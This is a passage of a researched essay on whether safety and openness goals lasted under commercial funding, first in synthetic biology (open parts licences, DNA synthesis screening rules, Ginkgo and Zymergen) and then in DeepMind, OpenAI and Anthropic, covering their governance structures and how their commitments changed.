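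A part can also work well in one setting and badly in another, because neighbouring parts affect how strongly a cell uses it. Vivek Mutalik, Endy and colleagues worked on this problem at BIOFAB, an NSF-funded laboratory set up to make professional-quality parts. In 2013 they reported a set of genetic control elements that produced between half and twice the expected amount of protein about 93% of the time. Reliable parts were therefore possible, but making them required a specialist laboratory, which a licence could not provide.

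iGEM teams kept reusing a few basic parts, such as the switches that turn genes on, and left much of the catalogue unused. Meanwhile, made-to-order DNA became much cheaper. A researcher who can buy almost any sequence online needs the information about a part more than a physical sample, and newer ways of joining DNA do not need BioBrick ends. These technical changes probably did more than any investor to make the original standard less important.

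### What the open licences do

A programmer automatically owns the copyright in their software and can give everyone permission to use it at no cost, but an inventor who wants to control a genetic part usually needs a patent, which costs thousands of dollars. The foundation's lawyers therefore designed a contract that works with or without a patent. Fischer, Crews and colleagues, including Endy, published it for comment as *The BioBrick Public Agreement v1 (draft)* (2009).

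A contributor signs one half of the agreement, which the BioBricks Foundation describes as an irrevocable promise not to assert any existing or future intellectual property rights over the part against users. Users accept the other half online. They can use the part for free, including commercially, but must credit the agreement and any contributor who asked for credit. They do not have to share their improvements, so a company can build a proprietary product from these parts. A contributor cannot waive a patent that belongs to somebody else, so users have to check for those themselves.

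Nobody knows how many people have used the agreement, because the foundation decided not to record users. Addgene began distributing parts under it in the mid-2010s. The ERC Association, which promotes NSF research centres, says SynBERC researchers supported the arrangement, but its published text accidentally includes an editor's comment that the writer "could not find a direct connection".

When one laboratory sends another a sample, their universities usually sign a material transfer agreement. The standard versions often forbid the recipient to pass the sample on or sell anything made with it. OpenPlant's *Opening up Global Biotech Innovation* (2018) announced the foundation's second instrument, an alternative called the OpenMTA. According to the John Innes Centre's *Opening the way for global innovation in biotech*, the agreement allows redistribution and commercial use, and spares university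 offices from negotiating each transfer separately.

The benefits are clearest far from the main suppliers. An early adopter in Chile told the University of Cambridge that local laboratories could now share imported materials with each other, which would reduce shipping costs and delays. British research councils paid for OpenPlant, so openness also depended on public money.

Linda Kahl, the foundation's lawyer, told the John Innes Centre that she would like the OpenMTA to be the default within five years, Science & Enterprise reported. That period ended in 2023, and no published count shows that the OpenMTA became the default. A university has little to lose by signing, but its technology office may still prefer terms that preserve the chance of a valuable patent. One project put openness into practice on a larger scale: in 2017 the foundation and a biotechnology company began a programme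 to make 10,000 synthetic genes available to researchers free of charge.

### From a promise to check orders to a federal rule

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders by checking what customers order and who they are. In 2006 few were required to. OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006) cited a survey in which only five of twelve suppliers systematically checked their orders. More than 300 people had attended the meeting in Berkeley that May. The draft declaration, which listed Endy as the contact for comments, proposed that a working group write better screening software and give it away. It also urged every supplier to screen orders and researchers to avoid suppliers that didn't. In its other two resolutions, it promised only further discussion.

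Before the meeting began, ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) announced an open letter from 38 organisations, including environmentalists, trade unionists and experts on biological weapons. They wanted public debate and regulation instead of self-governance. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said that scientists creating new life forms "cannot be allowed to act as judge and jury". The letter, as reproduced by Sciences Citoyennes, concerned a planned "community-wide vote" on safety resolutions. The draft that followed the meeting mentions no vote, only a plan to ask participants whether they wanted to sign.

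The critics did not stop self-regulation, but they noticed that the scientists defined safety narrowly. Screening may stop an outsider from buying a pathogen's genes, but it doesn't keep a respected laboratory from misjudging its own organism or farmers from losing their market to engineered yeast.

Sloan paid for work on some of these wider questions. One early grant supported *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007), a study of policy options. Others went to the Wilson Center and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Olsiewski (2009), presenting the programme for Sloan, listed "a cadre of young scholars" working on ethics and policy among its aims. Sloan and SynBERC also funded workshops on ecological risks, according to MIT News.

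Sloan's small budget had a large effect because there were few other funders. The Wilson Center found that less than 1% of federal synthetic biology funding went to research on risk, and a similar share to ethical and social questions. Together these came to about $16 million at most over seven years, compared with Sloan's nearly $10 million over a decade. The Wilson Center, a Sloan grantee, had a reason to draw attention to the gap, but it took its figures from federal records.

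In 2009, before the government acted, several of the largest DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers. That November, the Department of Health and Human Services released a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) for comment. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, consortium members relied more on human review than the government's method did, although the government's check was finer in another respect.

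The rules then changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* document most of these steps:

| Date | US government action | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Final guidance for suppliers | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| April 2024 | Framework that ties research money to screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
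| May 2025 | Order to revise or replace the framework within 90 days | Unclear |
| November 2026 | New national policy with outside checks and penalties | Recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027 |

The replacement was 15 months late. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House science office that more than 400 days had passed without a clear sign of a new framework (Ossoff 2026).

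Under the new policy, funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from suppliers on a public list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the measurement institute NIST will set standards and test screening services, whereas the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

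The main gap in the new U.S. DNA screening policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, is that it covers only federal grantees. Private companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A future president can revise the policy, and NIST has to do its part only if it has the money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is a nonprofit that campaigns for screening, but scientists quoted elsewhere share its concerns. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, says Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. It also reports doubts about whether NIST will get enough money. Endy was collecting comments on the voluntary version twenty years earlier.

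### How nonprofits kept screening going

Sloan stopped making grants for synthetic biology in 2014, but other nonprofits, including iGEM, took up the work. iGEM's safety staff review teams' plans, and teams need permission before they use riskier organisms or parts. In 2010 an iGEM team from Virginia Tech and a French engineering school wrote an open-source screening program to test the federal guidance.

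The Nuclear Threat Initiative helped create the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024 and offers suppliers a free screening tool. The 2006 meeting had hoped to see such software within about a year, but it took 18 years to get a permanent home. Tessa Alexanian, who led the tool's development, had worked on safety at iGEM, the founders' student competition. In November 2026 she moved to Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder, to run its DNA security programme.

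In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out Sentinel's targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want legitimate researchers to be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, which is close to what the founders meant by openness. As far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing the machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They admit that advances in technology could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they say they would change their plans.

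### The ethicists inside SynBERC

The NSF wanted SynBERC to consider the social side of its work, and from 2006 the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led its "human practices" team. He and his main collaborator, Gaymon Bennett, a scholar of ethics and religion, wanted to work alongside the biologists and influence which problems they chose and how they prepared for danger. Ethics programmes attached to big science projects usually study the consequences of research that scientists have already planned.

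In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and Bennett judged the experiment a failure. The biologists were mostly polite but had little reason to change anything, since their grants, publications and prospects of starting companies did not depend on cooperating with anthropologists. The NSF could require an ethics team, but it did not make the engineers share decisions with one. Rabinow and Bennett put much of the blame on this imbalance of power.

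Their book gives one side of the dispute. The engineers might reply that they needed practical advice and got difficult philosophical vocabulary instead. Still, the case is a warning against treating safety staff or budget lines as evidence that a safety goal has survived. SynBERC had both, but the people it brought in to think about danger concluded that they could not affect the research. Screening didn't depend on persuading scientists, because a supplier can refuse to ship an order whatever the customer thinks.

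### What Ginkgo told investors

Knight, a computer science professor, also co-founded Ginkgo Bioworks, the field's best-known company. BioWorld describes the other founders as four MIT graduate students. Ginkgo engineers cells for other companies in automated laboratories that it calls foundries. It also keeps a private library of genetic designs and engineered strains, which it calls its codebase, and tells investors that the library becomes more valuable with each project. The registry was based on much the same idea, except that everyone could use the results.

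Ginkgo went public in September 2021 by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a business to merge with. Fortune (2021) reported that the founders had first expected an ordinary flotation, but SPACs were popular at the time, and 330 of them had raised nearly $105 billion that year by early July. The merger valued Ginkgo at $15 billion and raised over $1.63 billion, according to a notice to shareholders on Newsfile. That was about twice what the US government had spent on synthetic biology from 2008 to 2014.

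Three weeks later Scorpion Capital, a short seller that stood to profit if Ginkgo's share price fell, published a 175-page attack on the company. Fierce Biotech's *Ginkgo Bioworks 'a hoax for the ages,' says activist short seller firm* reports Scorpion's central charge, that much of Ginkgo's revenue came from customers it had helped create and invested in, so its own money was coming back as sales. The shares fell at least 20% in about an hour.

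Accountants call such customers related parties. SWFI's *Ginkgo Bioworks Called a Colossal Scam by Short Seller Scorpion Capital* reports Scorpion's claim that they accounted for 65% of foundry revenue in 2019 and 72% later. Ginkgo rejected the accusation of fraud. It had not hidden the relationships, since its balance sheets separately list related parties' payments for future work, at $65 million and $72 million in two years reproduced by edgar.tools. The main dispute was over whether these customers represented genuine demand. Outside investors had also put money into several of the start-ups, which supports Ginkgo's position. But two of the main investors, Viking Global and Bill Gates's family office, also owned shares in Ginkgo, so they weren't independent judges of its services.

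Shareholders sued, and a court's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Actions* lists claims against directors and others that include breach of duty, gross mismanagement and waste of company assets. A settlement would not establish whether Scorpion was right. By August 2024 Ginkgo's shares had fallen well below a dollar, and the company combined every 40 into one. An investor who had bought at the original $10 would then have needed a share price of $400 to break even.

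Ginkgo's revenue fell by 25% to $170 million in 2025, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Its chief executive, Jason Kelly, now wants to focus on laboratories that robots and AI can run. A founder of the open programme later saw better business prospects in a private collection, and investors briefly agreed, but none of this shows that Ginkgo took money away from open parts.

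### What the regulator found at Zymergen

Zymergen, a Californian company, used engineered microbes to develop new materials. It raised about $530 million when it went public in April 2021, and its only commercial product was Hyaline, a film for electronic displays. That August it said it expected no product revenue for the year, and its shares fell by about three quarters in a day. Ginkgo bought the company in 2022, and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

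Govind (2024), in *Zymergen Pays $30 Million to Settle SEC's Misleading IPO Charges*, reports that Zymergen told investors that the market for its film Hyaline was worth $1 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that this estimate included types of display that the film was poorly suited to. Fenwick's *SEC Charges Biotech Co. with Misleading IPO Investors* adds that Zymergen gave analysts revenue forecasts higher than its internal estimates and later misrepresented how close customers were to buying. BCLP's *SEC penalizes company for "unsupported hype"* (2024) reports that the finance team prepared forecasts for the initial public offering without consulting the sales team.

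In September 2024 Zymergen agreed to pay $30 million, about 6% of what it had raised, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC said the company had misled investors with "what amounted to unsupported hype". Cooley PubCo (2024) notes that a court also let shareholders pursue claims against several venture capital funds, which they accused of controlling the company before it went public. The case is unusually strong evidence about hype because a regulator compared the company's public numbers with its private ones. Historians of other fields mostly have to infer that promises went beyond the facts.

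Hyaline's failure mostly hurt shareholders, though. It did not make genetic parts less open or DNA orders less safe, and Zymergen had not taken over a charity's project. The company is more an example of an investment bubble than of displaced goals, although such failures may make it harder for the next company with a socially useful product to raise money.

### Why safety lasted better than openness

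Both goals, legal openness and safety, barely pass the first check. Knight's 2003 paper was about making parts reliable and easy to combine, and the written commitment to legal openness came later. The safety goal was written down in 2006, in a draft that participants had not yet signed.

Neither openness nor safety got much of the money. No budget tracks spending on openness, and research on risk received less than 1% of US government funding. That percentage excludes screening itself, which suppliers pay for as a business expense. Organisations such as iGEM and Addgene still support sharing, and others such as IBBIS and Sentinel support screening.

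Safety efforts have achieved more than open licensing. Researchers can get many parts under open terms, but those terms did not become the norm. In one survey, only five of twelve suppliers screened DNA orders, but screening later became a condition of federal research funding, with penalties for noncompliance.

Screening probably gained ground because governments and industry wanted it too. Governments fear biological attacks even without prompting from nonprofits. Suppliers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost, and major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits support from both parties and from industry for the policy's momentum, but warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and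 Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Openness had no comparable allies. Each contributor has to give up something that might be valuable, while most of the benefit goes to others.

Screening was also a specific request to a few companies. Anyone could check whether they had complied, which is much harder to do with "open and ethical" engineering.

But the concern with safety lasted partly because it became narrower. The 2006 draft also called for discussion of "biological justice", and the open letter's signatories wanted the public to have a say in what scientists built. Both ideas have far less support than screening. Even screening had no settled federal framework for 18 months after the order of May 2025, and worries that AI could help people make pathogens have since added to the pressure for rules. Without that pressure, screening might well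 have remained entirely voluntary.

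## The record of safety-motivated money in AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took some of their earliest money from people who feared what advanced AI might do. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested in Anthropic and stood to profit if it grew. Tallinn had already invested in DeepMind. An investor who fails to influence a company still owns shares in it, so an investment is weaker evidence of concern for safety than a grant.

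### DeepMind and the missing ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That year Hassabis and Legg spoke at a conference of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about superhuman AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was one of the institute's donors. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz credits its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with introducing Thiel to Hassabis and Legg.

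Tallinn and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, then invested in DeepMind. Founders Fund had its own investors to repay, so its money doesn't clearly count as safety-motivated. Tallinn's more plausibly does. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, notes that Tallinn also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on such dangers, though both came after his first stake in DeepMind.

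Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never published the board's members or powers, and three years later The Guardian was still trying to find out who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders sought a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

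| DeepMind's commitment | Early wording | Later wording | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Solve intelligence" (early 2010s) | To build AI responsibly to benefit humanity (2020s) | Google's management |
| Ethics board | Reported condition of the sale (2014) | No published board or terms | The parties to a private contract, if it is in the contract |
| Weapons | Google's AI principles ruled them out (2018) | Google removed the pledge (February 2025) | Google's management |

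DeepMind's stated purpose sounds more safety-conscious now than it did at the start, but outsiders have less influence over the company. Tallinn and the other investors gave up whatever votes they had when they sold their shares to Google. The contract is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise or let an informal one lapse.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million

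OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion. By OpenAI's count, donors eventually gave about $130 million.

Nearly a quarter of the $130 million came from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI had approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered a broader grant of $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs. In exchange, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership more than on what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy also knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making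 AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy thought that safety research would need to be done at the companies that employed the best AI researchers, and that their interest would make the subject respectable. It expected OpenAI to be extremely important, and far more influential than groups that worked only on risk, if world-changing AI arrived within about 20 years. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, because some discoveries might be too dangerous to share. By 2017 OpenAI was saying that it would keep some technologies private for safety, and Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement.

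Open Philanthropy was also glad that OpenAI had other sources of money, since a group that depends on one donor becomes accountable mainly to that donor. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, the other funding gave OpenAI less reason to comply with Open Philanthropy's wishes.

Critics objected at once, including Hoffman, who described the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* as the purchase of a board seat. He argued that OpenAI presented ordinary capabilities work as a route to safe superintelligence, and that this would divert money from groups working on the real problem, such as MIRI. Seven months later, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017), an eighth of OpenAI's grant.

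The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually frank, but the shared house is also a reason to think the published case for the grant is incomplete, because the housemates could have settled a lot in conversation.

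Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. It did not renew the grant, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Most of the board's discussions from those years are private, so outsiders can't tell much about what the seat achieved.

### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

The dispute between Musk and OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that it would share less of its science as it got closer to powerful AI, and Musk agreed. By 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than donors were giving. Musk wanted control of a for-profit version and left the board in 2018 after failing to get it.

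In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to human-level AI first. In March 2019 it created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023.

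In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also held shares they would soon be able to sell at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee.

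There is only thin evidence for reading Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as a contest between safety and money. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, though OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The episode is much better evidence of the limits of the board's power. The board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and Microsoft's computers.

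In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The change removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI agree to conditions, including a safety committee that can stop a release. At first, though, almost all the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

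| OpenAI's commitment | Early wording | Later wording | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To build safe AI and spread its benefits widely (2017 summary by Open Philanthropy) | "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (2026) | The Foundation, which appoints the directors, and the two attorneys general |
| Openness | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (2015) | Some technologies kept private for safety (by 2017) | Nobody outside OpenAI |
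| Profit | Investors' returns capped at up to 100 times (2019) | Ordinary shares without a cap (October 2025) | No longer applies |

Commercial pressure can't explain all these changes. OpenAI adopted the current wording of its mission in the 2018 charter, before it had a profit-making arm, and it began to retreat from openness with the approval of its largest safety-minded donor. The loss of the profit cap is much harder to explain without investors.

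Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued over its move away from its original form as a nonprofit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion and lost in May 2026. Open Philanthropy had even weaker grounds to sue, since its published terms gave it a partnership but no shares.

Few charitable grants have ever produced as much money for charity as the donations to OpenAI. The Foundation's shares were worth about a thousand times what donors had given, and OpenAI says the Foundation will begin with $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on AI's risks and benefits. But Open Philanthropy gave money to influence how a company built AI, and funding medical research does not replace that influence.

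### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with five colleagues. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), on how Anthropic made Jaan Tallinn a billionaire, reports that Dario Amodei asked him for money early in 2021. Tallinn, who had funded AI safety work for years, led a $124 million round that May. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. INDmoney, an Indian broker, gives Anthropic's valuation as $550 million. If that includes the new money, the investors bought nearly a quarter of the company.

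Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second round in April 2022, and FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million raised. He said he was making money in order to give it away, and AI risk was one of his causes, but a jury later convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers, so it is doubtful that the money was his to invest. After FTX collapsed, its administrators had to sell the stake to repay creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and the proceeds at $884 million, although that sum covered only about two thirds of the shares, and the rest were sold later in 2024. The largest buyer was an investment company belonging to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala. Investors can sell their shares to anyone, or lose them, and the new owners may not share their reasons for buying.

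Much larger companies had invested by then. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and put in about $8 billion, for a stake worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised $107.3 billion from the offering and a private sale combined, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading.

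### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI and tried to design a sturdier structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a separate body to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members with no financial interest in the company. The members would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

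Critics doubted that the Trust had real power, because Anthropic had not published the Trust's terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. After the company's charter became available, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* was more reassuring. The Trust held a special class of share, and the company could not take away the holder's powers as long as that share existed.

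Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its flotation, describes the arrangement in much more detail. The Trust elects a majority of the board. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose three. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters and can't earn them any profit. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Ordinary investors can vote, but the filing says they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

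The early safety-minded investors lost little formal control to Amazon and Google. Control stayed with the founders and a Trust that now has more seats than Anthropic first promised. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed how readily employees with valuable shares can side with a chief executive.

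The Trust's members have also changed. Two of the first five were Christiano, by then a leading safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who had founded New Harvest. Both soon left for reasons related to their other work. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

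| Anthropic's commitment | Early wording | Wording in 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (2023) | The same, with "responsible" added | Directors, and shareholders who sue |
| Trust | Chooses one of five directors, rising to three (2023) | Chooses four of seven | The Trust, unless founders and employees overrule it |
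| Pausing | Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay only under narrower conditions | Anthropic's board |

The legal purpose is weaker protection than it sounds. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how directors balance its aims, but usually only if they hold at least $2 million of shares. Members of the public, whom the purpose is meant to benefit, can't sue. Courts also give directors a lot of discretion over how to balance the aims.

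Suppliers may have more practical influence than shareholders. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing. Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which over a year would fall slightly short of those payments. It can cover the difference with the money it raised in November, and its revenue is growing quickly, but it would find it hard to stop selling new models for long. Some supply contracts also set conditions on financing, though Zinner notes that this doesn't show any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

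### How the promise to pause changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models and a pause in training if those safeguards weren't ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that people compared such policies to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

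Anthropic could always loosen its commitments, because it had written the policy and could amend it. The second version, in October 2024, made the safeguards more flexible but kept the principle that the company would hold back if it could not meet them. The third, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised more public reporting on risks.

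That reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have said the same in 2023. It already had rivals when it made the original promise, and a promise to pause is only useful when a company would rather not pause. Anyone who invested or took a job because of the first policy had good reason to feel the terms had changed.

Anthropic still holds back sometimes. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model, according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Because a voluntary delay costs the company money, it is better evidence of intent than a mission statement, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait next time. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down the frontier by itself and wants most such measures to apply to the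 whole industry.

### How small the early money became

Safety-minded funders supplied most of Anthropic's starting money and a large part of OpenAI's. Within a few years, their contributions were tiny compared with what commercial investors had added.

| Company | Earlier date | Early funders' share of capital | Later date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (investments) | Before January 2014 | Unknown, because the sums are private | After the sale to Google | None |
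| OpenAI (grants and donations) | End of 2018 | Nearly all | Early 2023 | About 1% |
| Anthropic (investments) | April 2022 | Up to 89% | October 2026 | About 0.4% |

The OpenAI figures compare all donations, about $130 million, with Microsoft's commitments of about $13 billion, though not every donor was mainly concerned with safety. Open Philanthropy's grant alone was about 23% of the donations and 0.2% of the later total. For Anthropic, the table generously counts the whole first round and FTX's $500 million as safety-motivated. By that count, safety-motivated money made up $624 million of the $704 million total in 2022. PitchBook (2026) put the company's total capital at $126.8 billion earlier in 2026, and Mowshowitz gives $141 billion by October. The flotation raised about $117 billion more after costs, which reduced the safety-motivated share to about 0.2%.

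Early investors own more of a company than these percentages suggest, because they bought when shares were cheap. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion, or roughly 1% of the company at its value after the first day of trading. He has funded AI safety groups for years, and his stake could pay for far more of their work than the amount he invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy could not have earned such a return from a grant to OpenAI.

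### How researchers left a nonprofit to automate work

Donors can also pay to train people who then use their skills for a different purpose. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks how fast AI is improving and how much computing it uses. Open Philanthropy has been its main funder, and people who worry about AI rely on its figures. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated office tasks for training AI. Besiroglu announced that its goal was "the full automation of all work".

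Some of Epoch's supporters felt betrayed. They had valued its research as a way to help society prepare for powerful AI, and now some of its researchers were trying to speed up the arrival of such AI. Trust was already low because Epoch had built a difficult mathematics test with money from OpenAI without telling all the contributing mathematicians about the funding. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

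The founders of Mechanize replied that automation would make people much richer. They had argued publicly for some time that fears of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated, so they hadn't suddenly changed sides for money. Donors got the careful forecasts they had paid for. A grant-maker can ask about applicants' views before funding them, but it can hardly forbid researchers to take another job afterwards. Mechanize was also a new company with its own investors, and Epoch continued its research, so Epoch lost people more than it changed its goal. New Harvest also lost scientists to industry, but it was proud of them.

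### Whether safety requires a place at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended their growth as necessary for safety. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AI's effects on society, because advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers needed to work with them. Those models are very expensive to train, so the companies need investors and customers. Open Philanthropy accepted much of this argument when it made its 2017 grant.

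The argument is partly right, because researchers can't test a model's behaviour without access to it, and officials do listen to companies that build the strongest systems. But researchers can get access without owning the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading companies' models without training rivals to them, although it depends on the companies to cooperate. The argument also sets no limit on how much a company should do to keep up. Anthropic could use it equally well to justify staying slightly behind its competitors or getting ahead of them.

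Critics say companies gave up whichever promises became expensive to keep. OpenAI's profit cap, Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's original promise to pause fit that pattern, but the growth of the Trust's voting power and Anthropic's recent delay do not. When Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the Trust, he said he was impressed by how far the commitment to safety had "endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved". He had seen more than any outside critic, but his statement appeared in an Anthropic announcement, which was unlikely to include harsh criticism.

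Tallinn backed Anthropic, but his public views conflict with its plans. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people failed to keep AI under control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to training new models, while allowing people to keep using existing ones. He also welcomed the US government's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. He was most worried that AI is now helping to build more AI. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on that process, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

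## Did safety-motivated money speed up AI capabilities?

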